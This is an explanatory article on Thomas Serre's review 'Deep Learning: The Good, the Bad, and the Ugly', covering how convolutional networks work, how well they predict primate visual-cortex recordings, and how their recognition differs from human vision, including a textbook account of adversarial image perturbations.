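# Thomas Serre's review "Deep Learning: The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly"

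## What does the review argue, and how has it been used?

Thomas Serre, a computational neuroscientist at Brown University, published *Deep Learning: The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* in the *Annual Review of Vision Science* in August 2019. The article reviews deep neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many layers of simple units. By 2019 these networks had become the dominant method for recognising objects in photographs, and some researchers reported that they did it better than people. Serre rejected the conclusion that engineers had more or less solved vision. He accepted only part of a second conclusion, that a network which recognises objects as well as a person must work roughly as the visual brain does and therefore explains it.

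### How the networks work

Most of the review is about convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN receives an image as a grid of pixel values. Its first layer has a set of small filters, each a grid of numbers called weights. The network places a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, and small or negative where it does not. The network repeats this at every position with the same weights, an operation called convolution, so it does not have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each part of the image.

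Next, a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative sum with zero, using the function $f(x) = \max(0, x)$. Pooling then reduces each small neighbourhood of results to its maximum or mean, which shrinks the map and makes the exact position of a feature matter less. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, so their filters respond to combinations of features over increasingly large parts of the image. The final layers are fully connected, meaning that every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before, and they turn the features into a score for each category. The network is called "feedforward" because signals run only from pixels to scores.

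Nobody sets the weights by hand. During training the network receives a labelled photograph, and a cost function $C$ expresses the mismatch between its scores and the right label as a single number. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how much $C$ would change if each weight $w$ changed slightly. It starts at the last layer and moves towards the first, using the chain rule of calculus to get each layer's derivatives from those of the layer above. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the cost,

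$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial C}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and the cycle repeats over a very large number of images. Serre puts much of deep learning's spread down to free software that computes these derivatives automatically, so that work which used to take months took minutes. As an account of how brains learn, backpropagation has long looked implausible, because error signals have to travel backwards through the network. He notes that theorists have since proposed more plausible approximations.

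### From models of the cortex to ImageNet

The design of these networks came from neuroscience. Object recognition in primates depends on the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that runs from V1, where neurons respond to simple features such as oriented bars, through V4 to inferotemporal cortex (IT), where they respond to complex shapes and whole objects. Along the way, neurons become more selective about what they respond to and less sensitive to where it appears. Kunihiko Fukushima in 1980, and Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio in 1999, imitated this progression with alternating layers of filtering and pooling. Serre credits Fukushima's model with the rectified unit and shared weights, and Riesenhuber and Poggio's with max pooling.

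Serre trained in this tradition and built such models himself, some with Poggio. In *Hopfield and Hinton's neural network revolution and the future of AI* (Wang and Wyble, 2024), Wyble, a psychologist, recalls his fascination that Serre's early models could classify natural images years before the breakthrough of 2012. They were not very accurate, however. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) remark in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* that models of this family never got close to human performance on real-world tasks.

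Modern CNNs differ from the earlier cortical models mainly in how they learn. In the cortical models, the filtering layers learned features that occur often in natural scenes, without labels and whether or not those features helped recognition. Only the final classification layers used labels. A modern CNN uses labels to train every layer, which takes an enormous number of labelled pictures.

From 2010, the annual ImageNet challenge gave every team the same training set, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and scored their programs on images the programs had not seen. Each photograph has only one label, even if it shows several things, so the organisers allowed five guesses per image. That way, a program would not fail just for naming the apple in a picture labelled "strawberry". Top-5 error is the share of test images for which all five guesses are wrong. Random guessing would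 give an error of 99.5%.

| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (hand-designed features) | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE (hand-designed features) | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (CNN, 8 layers) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai (several CNNs averaged) | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (CNN, 22 layers) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (CNN, 152 layers) | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet (CNN) | 2.25% |

The error rates up to 2014 come from the organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the last two from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organisers also list a 2010 entry from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, codenamed Hminmax, which got 54.4% of the images wrong. Its name and team suggest that it descended from the Riesenhuber and Poggio model.

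Most histories of deep learning, including Serre's, begin with AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. Serre writes that it cut the previous year's error by over 60%, but the organisers' figures show a fall from 25.8% to 16.4%, a cut of about 36%. Even a version of AlexNet that used extra training data, with an error of 15.3%, achieved a cut of only 41%. Serre may have given the share of the error that remained, since 16.4 is 64% of 25.8. The improvement was still large, because the runner-up in 2012 had an error of 26.2%, no better than the previous year's winner.

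The later gains came largely from depth. Very deep networks had been hard to train because the error signal fades as it travels back through the layers. ResNet's designers addressed this by adding the input of each block of layers to its output, so that a block computes $x + F(x)$ and the signal can bypass those layers. ResNet was the first network with an error rate below the human rate of about 5%.

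Serre himself warns that the human error rate is uncertain. It rests on one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, getting 5.1% wrong. A second annotator practised on 100, labelled 258, and got 12.0% wrong. Of the first annotator's mistakes, 37% involved fine distinctions, such as those between the more than 120 kinds of dog in the set, and another 24% came from not realising that the right category was on the list. A network that beats this score has learned the ImageNet categories very well, but the benchmark was not designed to test whether it sees better than a person.

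Serre was more impressed by how well the learned features transferred. Researchers could take a network trained on ImageNet, freeze its convolutional layers, retrain only the top, and get good results on quite different visual tasks. Computational neuroscientists had long hoped to discover how the ventral stream acquires such general-purpose features. They now had a system that acquired them, but through a form of learning that most neuroscientists in the field thought brains could not use.

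### The argument

The "good" in the title refers to how well deep networks fit brain data. Networks trained on ImageNet predicted recordings from the visual cortex better than earlier models had, and their successive layers corresponded roughly to successive areas of the ventral stream. However, deeper networks such as VGG did not fit the recordings significantly better than AlexNet did. Neuroscientists had long supposed that a single feedforward sweep through the visual cortex is enough for rapid recognition, and Serre argues that this idea is at least computationally sound because a feedforward program can sort natural photographs.

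The "bad" is that this success did not extend to human behaviour. Serre relies on rapid categorisation experiments, in which people judge pictures quickly. This favours the networks because it leaves people little time for attention or feedback processing in the brain. Even so, networks and people differed in their decisions on individual images and relied on different parts of the picture.

Serre's "ugly" category covers failures that computer scientists had found in their own systems. Barely visible changes to an image could fool a network, unfamiliar kinds of noise caused errors, and networks seemed unable to do tasks that required comparing shapes. Serre suspects that memorisation explains much of this. Networks with tens of millions of weights can learn ImageNet almost perfectly even when its labels are randomly shuffled, which leaves no rule to find. High accuracy on a familiar benchmark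 therefore does not prove that a network has learned anything general.

Serre then suggests a remedy. If CNNs resemble the brain's first fast sweep of an image, they presumably lack the processes the brain uses when it has longer to look. His candidates are attention, memory and recurrence (loops that let a system keep processing the same image). He also predicts that automatically tuning the existing building blocks will keep raising accuracy but will probably not produce "truly intelligent seeing machines".

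The review closes with six summary points, which come to this:

1. Neuroscientists first identified the building blocks of deep networks, but computer scientists drove all the recent progress by adding blocks of their own.
2. Training networks for large-scale categorisation at first also improved explanations of the visual cortex.
3. That improvement seems to have hit a ceiling, and networks and people use different visual strategies.
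4. Networks generalise beyond their training data less well than researchers had thought, and their capacity for visual reasoning looks limited.
5. These limits suggest that vision needs computations that CNNs do not have.
6. Attention, memory and other feedback mechanisms, partly inspired by neuroscience, are promising additions.

Nearly everything about the remedy hangs on the fifth point, which is an inference and the least secure item on the list. A network may fail at a task because it lacks a mechanism. It may also fail because it is too small, or because it saw the wrong pictures or practised the wrong task, and most of the experiments that Serre cites were not designed to tell these apart. His history sits a little awkwardly with his advice, too. On his own telling, the leap of 2012 came after engineers had dropped a biological constraint on learning, which is not an obvious reason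 to expect the next leap from neuroscience. (It is not a reason to rule it out either, given where convolution and pooling came from.)

### How other researchers have used it

People have cited the review for different purposes. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, recommend it as one of three accessible introductions to deep networks. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, draw only on the "good", citing the review and four other works for the remark that AI models give scientists new tools for studying the brain and behaviour. Funke and colleagues cite it for the "ugly", as an example of the claim that feedforward networks cannot learn to judge whether two shapes are the same. The review also seems to have been used in teaching,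 since a course folder on a Harvard laboratory's website contains a copy downloaded through Harvard's subscription in December 2019.

The review is the second of three in its journal on deep networks as models of biological vision. In the first volume, in 2015, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte introduced the networks to vision scientists as a new modelling framework and wrote that they learn the shapes that go with each category. In 2019, Serre reported evidence that they pick up local edges but seem to have no access to an object's overall shape. In 2023, Wichmann and Geirhos focused on how people recognise objects at a glance. They concluded that networks were excellent scientific tools and "promising—but not yet adequate" as models of that behaviour.

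Serre's verdict was not unusual in 2019. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, had already described enormous successes alongside clear limitations, and doubted that the networks in their current form would be the best route either to general-purpose machines or to understanding the brain. Perhaps for that reason, no one seems to have published a critique of the review itself. Researchers have instead debated claims that it shares with other work.

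Funke and colleagues come closest to a direct reply. They trained ResNet-50, a standard feedforward network, on the set of visual puzzles that Serre had cited as a failure, and it reached high accuracy on all 23. They also argue that if a network with attention solves a problem that a small network without it cannot, this shows that attention is sufficient in that setting, but not that it is necessary. Serre was one of the researchers who commented on an earlier version of their paper.

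A paper by Bowers and colleagues, which listed many psychological findings that deep networks fail to reproduce, set off a broader exchange. A group at the University of Tübingen replied in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023). They agreed that the field needs more research inspired by vision science and not just higher accuracy. But they pointed out that for many of the findings, no traditional model of vision succeeds either, so they preferred to treat the list as a set of problems for future models. They also argued that "today's limitations are often tomorrow's successes". The same objection applies to Serre, who drew a conclusion about what vision requires from the performance of 2010s networks.

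## How well do recognition networks predict activity in the visual brain?

Serre's case for the "good" in his title rests on neural predictivity, the share of variation in recorded brain responses that researchers can predict from a network's internal activity. Readers can easily misread this statistic if they don't know how neuroscientists calculate it.

### From a network's layer to a neuron

Experimenters show a monkey thousands of pictures, several times each, while electrodes record how strongly neurons in one brain area fire just after each picture appears. They run the same pictures through a network already trained to recognise objects, without changing its weights, and record the activity of every unit in one layer. Because no unit corresponds in advance to any particular neuron, they use linear regression to find, for each neuron, the weighted sum of unit activities that best matches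 its firing on most of the pictures. They then use that sum to predict its firing on the rest. They repeat this for every layer and usually use the layer that predicts best as the model of that brain area.

Suppose a layer has two units, with activities $a$ and $b$. A neuron fires 5 times a second for a picture that leaves both units at 0, 9 times when $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, and 11 times when $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. The map that fits these three pictures is

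$$\hat{r} = 5 + 2a + 6b.$$

Four new pictures then test it:

| New picture | $a$ | $b$ | Predicted rate | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 11 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 17 | 16 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 19 | 20 |

The predicted and recorded rates have a correlation of 0.79, so the map accounts for 62% of the variance (0.79 squared). But neurons are noisy and respond somewhat differently each time the same picture is shown. If researchers estimate from repeated showings that even a perfect model could reach a correlation of only 0.9, they divide by that ceiling. This raises the score to 0.88, or 77% of the variance that any model could explain. Papers can therefore report the same fit as 0.79, 0.88, 62% or 77%, which makes it risky to compare their figures.

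Since 2018 many researchers have used Brain-Score, an online leaderboard that runs the same tests on every submitted network. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) describe its test for IT in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. The test uses 2,560 images and recordings from 168 electrodes. The regression is fitted to 90% of the images and predicts responses to the other 10%. The benchmark repeats this ten times and divides the resulting correlation by the best possible one.

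### The evidence behind the "good"

The IT recordings come from the same data as the founding result. In *Performance-Optimized Hierarchical Models Predict Neural Responses in Higher Visual Cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) used 5,760 pictures of 64 objects at varied positions, sizes and angles on unrelated backgrounds. They optimised a network to categorise objects and used neural data only to fit the final linear map. The network's top layer explained about 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, roughly double the figure for the best earlier models, and the layer below it gave the best fit to V4. Across the models they compared, which ranged from raw pixels to HMAX (the Riesenhuber and Poggio model), those that categorised better also fitted IT better, with a correlation of 0.87 in the plot that Lindsey reproduces in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system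 and deep neural networks*.

This was exciting because nobody had trained the network to resemble a brain. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, recall that a network trained only to classify objects matched neurons better than one trained end to end to predict their activity. Many took this to mean that the need to recognise objects had shaped IT. Other researchers have since got good fits from networks trained without labels, which weakens that interpretation.

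In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) trained simple classifiers on recorded IT activity and on network features to compare how useful each is for recognition. They corrected for noise and for the limited number of recording sites. AlexNet and the closely related ZFNet supported categorisation about as well as the IT recordings did.

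Serre cites half a dozen studies in which successive layers of a network match successive visual areas, and this match has held up in newer networks. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) tested DINOv3, a vision transformer (a network that splits an image into patches and learns which should influence one another). In human brain scans, shallow layers best predicted early visual areas and deep layers best predicted later ones. In magnetic recordings, which track activity over fractions of a second, the match with shallow layers also peaked earlier than the match with deep ones. But the correspondence is loose, with a correlation of only 0.35 between an area's distance from V1 and the depth of the layer that best predicted it.

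The most demanding test in Serre's review comes from Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*. They fitted a network to V4 neurons in monkeys. Starting from a noise image, they then adjusted the pixels to raise the network's predicted response for a chosen neuron, and showed the result to the monkey. These images typically produced responses about 40% stronger than the most effective natural pictures had. The researchers also tried, with partial success, to raise one neuron's activity while keeping its neighbours quiet. Because the synthetic images lay well outside the set used for fitting, they tested the network's predictions in a way that more photographs could not.

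### Has the fit hit a ceiling?

Serre had little neural evidence in 2019 for the ceiling he described. The finding that VGG fitted neural activity no better than AlexNet came from just two studies, one of V4 and one of neurons in the temporal lobe that respond to bodies. These studies gave reason to suspect a general limit but were hardly enough to establish one.

Later comparisons supported the suspicion. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine architectures with human IT activity, testing whether images that evoked similar responses in the brain also did so in the network. After training and fitting, all nine did well. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) tested markedly different networks on Brain-Score and found that their scores had a standard deviation below 0.03. The exception was V1, where networks with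 hand-built versions of known V1 properties scored clearly higher.

Linsley and colleagues go further and argue that the fit has started to worsen. On Brain-Score, networks improved as models of IT until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where they explained roughly half the neural variance. This accuracy counts only a network's first guess, a stricter test than the top-5 measure. The best scores drop among more accurate networks. The network at the turning point, VOneGRCNN-52e-full, is a recurrent CNN.

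Anyone can submit a model to Brain-Score, often with little information about how it was made, so Linsley and colleagues repeated the analysis on a public library of standardised networks. They tested about 370, from early CNNs to vision transformers pretrained on huge collections of internet data. On a relabelled version of ImageNet that five people had also been tested on, 111 networks scored within the human range and four scored above it. The neural recordings came from posterior IT in monkeys looking at different parts of natural scenes. In this analysis, the trend reversed at TResNet, a version of ResNet redesigned to run faster. EVA-02, a 2023 network with superhuman accuracy, fitted the recordings no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

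Gokce and Schrimpf ran the more controlled study. Instead of collecting finished networks, which differ in dozens of ways at once, they trained over 600 themselves and varied the architecture, the number of weights and the number of training images. They summarised the average fit to the visual areas with the curve

$$S = 0.48 - 0.55\,\tilde{C}^{-0.16},$$

where $\tilde{C}$ is the amount of computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ arithmetic operations. At $\tilde{C} = 10^4$ the curve gives a score of 0.35. A hundred times more computation raises that to 0.42, and a further hundred times to 0.45. No amount takes it past 0.48. Training without labels produced the same levelling-off. CNNs fitted the brain fairly well even before training, whereas vision transformers started low and needed far more data, but the families ended up in much the same place. Agreement with human behaviour,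 on the other hand, kept rising with scale.

The plateau is therefore well supported, but the decline is less so. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a type of curve that can flatten but not fall, so it could not have shown a decline. However, their individual networks also converged on similar scores, which one would not expect if scale itself did harm. The most accurate networks in the library tend to be recent, with different training data and designs, and any of these differences might lower the fit. Linsley and colleagues looked for a cause but found no design choice that explained the differences among the high-accuracy networks. Their abstract describes alignment as "plateauing—and in some cases worsening", which seems about right. Serre had little evidence for a ceiling, but his claim has held up, at least for networks trained on still images.

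Networks trained on video may have more room to improve. In *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, Kar (2026) compared image and video networks with macaque IT and found that predictive world models, which learn by predicting what comes next, matched it most closely. None of the networks reproduced how IT signals change during a response, when they mainly reflect an object's appearance at first and its motion later.

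### Pulling equal models apart

When hundreds of networks get nearly the same score, they may have found the same solution, or the test may be too easy to tell them apart. There is reason to suspect the test, because the regression can combine thousands of units into a decent prediction even when their features look nothing like the neuron's own. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) points out that two networks could make identical predictions for every image even if one contains a unit that matches the neuron exactly and the other needs a mixture of all its units. Restricting the regression to a few units made trained networks easier to distinguish from networks with random weights.

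Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, also controlled neurons, but did so to compare models. They used a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained version, meaning one trained on images altered to fool it. Both predicted the responses of neurons in the face-selective parts of IT about equally well. For each of the five most reliable recording sites, the researchers used each network to produce eleven graded variants of each of ten photographs, designed to raise or lower the neuron's firing in steps. They showed these to the monkey the next day. Images from the adversarially trained network changed the neurons' firing much as intended, with a correlation of 0.855 between intended and actual firing, against 0.470 for the standard network. In a second monkey the figures were 0.711 and 0.308. The adversarially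 trained network had altered the contours of faces, while the standard one had altered local textures such as hair and fur.

That result came from only two networks and ten sites, but a larger, later study, the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), points the same way. It reports that leading models that had seemed equally good at prediction differed in how well they could generate images to produce eleven target firing rates, some far beyond the neuron's normal range. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) adds that the failing models tend to generate fine, high-frequency patterns that neurons hardly respond to. Some models that cannot generate images that drive neurons can still predict which of another model's images will do so.

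Their explanation is simple enough to show with the earlier example. Add a third unit, $c$, that responds to very fine texture and stays near 0 in almost every photograph. The regression might give it a weight of 50 by accident:

$$\hat{r} = 5 + 2a + 6b + 50c.$$

The faulty weight barely affects predictions for photographs, because $50c$ is close to 0. But a program that searches for an image to raise $\hat{r}$ will increase $c$, since that raises $\hat{r}$ far more than other changes of the same size, and will fill the image with fine texture that the real neuron ignores. The weight also has little effect when the model is used to evaluate another model's images, as long as those look natural. In general, prediction depends on the product $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}$ of weights and image features, so it tests $\mathbf{w}$ only in directions in which natural images vary. Control moves the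 image along $\mathbf{w}$ itself, which exposes errors in every direction.

Other researchers search for images on which models make opposite predictions. Kriegeskorte, in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), gives the example of handwritten digits. People and models all read ordinary digits correctly, so these cannot distinguish the models, but a figure that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7 can. Prince and colleagues tried this with their two versions of ResNet-50, using images for which one version predicted high firing and the other low. Only the adversarially trained version's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' actual firing.

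### Does prediction reveal a shared mechanism?

Bowers and colleagues raised the underlying objection before most of these experiments, in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). They argue that a high score on natural images is correlational evidence, and that researchers have treated it as evidence of a shared mechanism. Many properties occur together in photographs, where things with the outline of a cat usually also have fur. A network that relied on fur could therefore score well at predicting neurons that respond to the outline. Psychologists separate such properties by varying one while holding others fixed, and Bowers and colleagues want models tested the same way.

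Golan, Taylor and colleagues replied in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses* (2023). They argue that the failure of today's networks counts against those networks, not against neural network modelling, and that researchers can learn from it what to build next. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to abandon the approach. It does not justify concluding that a network with a high score shares a mechanism with the brain, because when networks can express almost any hypothesis, researchers need tests that can reject some of them.

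DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, in *Let's move forward* (2023), defended the benchmarks themselves. They complained that Bowers and colleagues offered no better model and favoured a separate account for each phenomenon. Brain-Score, they said, could take in new comparisons between models and people as researchers devised them. That is a practical offer, and probably the strongest of the replies, because a model that takes any image and commits itself to a prediction is much easier to refute than a verbal theory. The trouble is that a leaderboard averages. A network could fail the one experiment that bears on its mechanism and lose very little in the ranking. (Serre also replied, with Linsley, and put the blame on training data and learning algorithms.)

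The control experiments show that Bowers and colleagues reasoned correctly. Two networks predicted brain responses to natural images equally well while relying on different features, as in the example of the cat. But researchers needed a neural network to generate the images that revealed this, and one of the two networks did rather well on the harder test, so the results also support those who wanted to improve the models.

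Even good control would leave much of the mechanism unknown. *System identification of neural systems* tested the standard comparison methods on recordings from an artificial network instead of a brain, so the right answer was known. The methods did not reliably identify which kind of architecture had produced the data, and their success depended partly on the choice of images. For learning, Raugel and colleagues found that the error signals computed by backpropagation predicted some human brain activity, but neither the timing nor the location of that activity followed the order in which the algorithm computes the signals. A network can therefore represent images somewhat as the visual cortex does without having learned to do so in the same way.

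## Do the networks recognise things as people do?

Networks that predict activity in the visual brain also make decisions much as people do, but only at a coarse level. Serre cites studies in which changes to an image affected networks and people in broadly similar ways during quick recognition tests. However, networks and people differ in which individual pictures they get wrong. Two observers can each get 80% of a set right while failing on different pictures, which suggests that they rely on different evidence.

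### Snap judgements

Serre's main example came from his own laboratory. Eberhardt, Cader and Serre (2016), in *How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?*, showed 204 people online a total of 1,800 grey photographs, each for 50 milliseconds. People had half a second to press one key for an animal and another for anything else. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to do the same task using the activity of each layer of AlexNet and two versions of VGG. Such a classifier draws a boundary between animal and non-animal pictures, so they used a picture's distance from the boundary as a measure of the network's confidence. For people, they used the share who got that picture right.

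Accuracy rose steadily with depth and reached 95% at the top of VGG16, against 77.4% for people. Agreement with people peaked about 70% of the way up, then fell. The network did better on snakes, worms and camouflaged animals, and people did better on typical views, such as a cat looking straight at the camera. Eberhardt and his co-authors suggested that at a glance people use features of intermediate complexity, simpler than those in a network's top layers.

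A control experiment with 77 other people counts against haste as the explanation. Accuracy rose from 74% to 84% when people had a full second to respond, but their agreement rose slightly with both the middle and top layers, so extra time did not make them resemble the top layers in particular. The picture itself still appeared for only 50 milliseconds, though.

### Shape, texture and missing parts

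People can name most objects from an outline. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested AlexNet and VGG-19 on 40 outline drawings that people recognised easily. Neither network's first guess was ever right, and VGG-19's top five guesses included the right answer for only two drawings. VGG-19 got 20 out of 40 with solid black silhouettes, so it could use some contour information.

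The researchers took silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly and rearranged their parts, leaving many of the local edges intact. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers altered the local contour and kept the overall form, the networks failed and people had no difficulty. Each succeeded where the other failed, which is much stronger evidence than a single failure that networks and people recognise shapes differently.

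It still concerns two networks from 2012 and 2014, and the result of another experiment in the paper is less clear than its reputation suggests. The researchers filled the silhouette of one object with the surface of another, such as a camel with zebra stripes. VGG-19's first guess matched the shape 5 times out of 40 and the texture 4 times, so it mostly recognised neither. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, nevertheless sums this up as classification by texture.

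Geirhos and colleagues found a clearer preference for texture in networks when they used pictures that combined, for example, the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. According to Wichmann and Geirhos, people almost always went by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet went by texture in 57% to 83% of cases, depending on the architecture.

Even a task that seems to require overall form may have a local solution. Funke and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to tell closed contours from open ones among distracting line fragments. It scored 99.95%, against 88% for people, but fell almost to chance when they changed the colour or thickness of the lines. A second network, which could use only patches 33 pixels wide, still got close to 90%. In these pictures a short edge with a loose end gave away an open contour, a clue that the researchers had not meant to leave. (ResNet-50 did not seem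 to depend on that particular clue.)

Networks that rely on texture do not necessarily organise textures as people do. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) compared how 12 CNNs grouped photographs of surfaces with human categories such as "striped" and "bumpy". The match was partial, and it was not significantly related to a network's Brain-Score, a measure of fit to brain recordings. Twelve networks are too few to rule out a modest relation, but a good fit to brain recordings evidently does not guarantee human-like perception of textures.

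Serre also cited an experiment in which Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs to the smallest piece that people could still recognise, then trimmed a little more. The last trim lowered the recognition rate by 71 percentage points for people but only 14 for the computer models. This suggested that people, unlike the models, depend on key features in an all-or-nothing way.

But Ullman and colleagues had chosen those crops because people could only just recognise them. A network's limit may be different, so its recognition need not drop sharply at the human one. When Funke and colleagues searched for the smallest crops that a network could recognise, they found that the difference no longer held. People and networks may still need different fragments, but Ullman and colleagues' experiment does not show that only people's recognition drops abruptly.

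Serre's laboratory tried to record the important fragments directly, using online games. The first, a collaborative game called Clicktionary, indicated that people and CNNs favoured different features. In its successor, ClickMe, players highlight the parts of a photograph that will help an artificial "student" recognise the object. Researchers combine many players' choices into a feature importance map. They make a similar map for a network by calculating how much a slight change to each pixel would alter the network's decision, and then correlate the two maps.

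ClickMe covered a large share of ImageNet, which let Linsley and colleagues compare networks of widely varying accuracy. Agreement with people rose at first, up to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that captured about half the variance in the human maps. Among more accurate networks it dropped steeply. Some of these used backgrounds and even watermarks, which people consider less important. (Researchers can also train networks to match the human maps.)

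The human data in this comparison look solid. Players agreed closely with one another, and the parts they chose helped other people recognise the object more than merely eye-catching parts. The network maps are weaker evidence. Wichmann and Geirhos argue that such maps do not yet explain what a network has learned. Adversarial training may also make the maps cleaner, which could raise their agreement with the human maps without an equal change in the network's strategy. Still, greater accuracy has clearly not brought the networks' maps closer to the human ones.

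### Why tiny changes can fool a network

The calculation behind these maps can also be used as a weapon. Training changes the weights to reduce the cost $C$. An attacker leaves the weights alone, works out how $C$ depends on each pixel of an image $x$, and changes the pixels to increase it:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial C}{\partial x}\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the size of the change, and the sign is $+1$ or $-1$ for each pixel. Every pixel's value changes by the same small amount, in whichever direction makes the correct label less likely.

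Suppose a toy classifier takes an image of 10,000 pixels, each with a value from 0 to 1. It multiplies each pixel by a weight of either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, adds up the results, and labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. If a photograph of a cat scores 0.5, an attacker can change the label by lowering each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raising each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change takes only 0.0001 off the total, but together they take off 1, so the score falls to $-0.5$ and the label becomes "dog". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.01.

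A real network built from ReLUs behaves like a single sum for changes small enough that no unit switches on or off, which helps explain why one step is often enough. In the toy classifier, the damaging pattern depends on the weights and not on the photograph, so one pattern can spoil many images. In a real network the best pattern varies from image to image, but a shared pattern can work if the best patterns for different images are similar enough. Serre cites "universal" patterns that fool a network on almost any image, as well as attacks that transfer between networks. Other attacks work in the physical world, using printed glasses or stickers on traffic signs.

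Wichmann and Geirhos describe changes to a photograph of bananas that alter no pixel by more than 1% of its range. ResNet-50 labels the result a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile, depending on the pattern of changes. Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no change this small could make a person who has a proper look at the picture see a crocodile, and they invite others to prove them wrong.

Zhou and Firestone found in 2019 that people could often anticipate the label a network would give to an adversarial image, even one that looked like nonsense. This doesn't by itself show that people and networks recognise things alike, because people can guess a network's answer without making the same mistake themselves. Funke and colleagues also point to later work by Dujmović and colleagues, which found that the choice of images and labels greatly affected how similar people and networks appeared.

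Elsayed and colleagues swayed people's judgements by altering images. They used larger changes than are needed to fool a network, showed each image for about 70 milliseconds, and asked people to choose between similar categories such as dog and cat. Even without the changes, people got only about 75% right under these conditions. The changes therefore affect human vision, but the effect was small, occurred on a hard task, and was far from making people mistake a banana for a crocodile.

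The main defence is adversarial training, which increases the change needed to fool a network. Wichmann and Geirhos still considered it the best available in 2023, but wrote that a decade of research had produced no principled solution. Networks trained this way also did especially badly on rotated and low-contrast images. Serre's criticism on this point still largely held four years after his review.

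### Unfamiliar pictures

Few of the images a camera records have been altered by an attacker, so ordinary generalisation matters more for everyday vision than resistance to attacks. In the 2018 study that Serre cites, Geirhos and colleagues asked people and three networks to sort the same distorted photographs into 16 categories. At a level of random noise where people still got 50–60% right, the networks performed at chance, about 6%. Training on one distortion made the networks better than people at that distortion but hardly helped with others. A network trained on one kind of noise could fail on another even when people could hardly tell the two apart.

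This gap in accuracy has largely closed. When Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images in 2021, those trained on at least 14 million images came close to human accuracy, and two exceeded it overall. Architecture made little systematic difference. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports 78% accuracy on the same tests for a large vision transformer trained on captioned internet images, against 72% for people. This is evidence against the view that CNNs failed because they lacked some brain mechanism, although huge collections of internet images may well contain many of the distortions that were new to earlier networks.

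CNNs can also fail when an image shifts slightly, which is stranger because engineers designed them to tolerate small shifts. Azulay and Weiss found in 2018 that moving an image by a few pixels could greatly change a network's output, and that deeper networks were more sensitive. A likely cause is subsampling, in which a layer keeps only some of its results. Suppose a filter gives 1, 9, 1, 1 along a row and the layer keeps the first and third values. It keeps 1 and 1, and loses the strong response. If the image moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 1, 1, 9, 1 and the layer keeps 1 and 9. Such differences can add up over many layers.

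Networks also do poorly on unusual viewpoints. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a test of eight networks that got 70–80% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right. On slightly unusual views of familiar objects, most fell below 20% and none reached 50%, while people recognised the examples at once. The experimenters had searched for views that were difficult for networks, so these figures are closer to worst-case than average performance.

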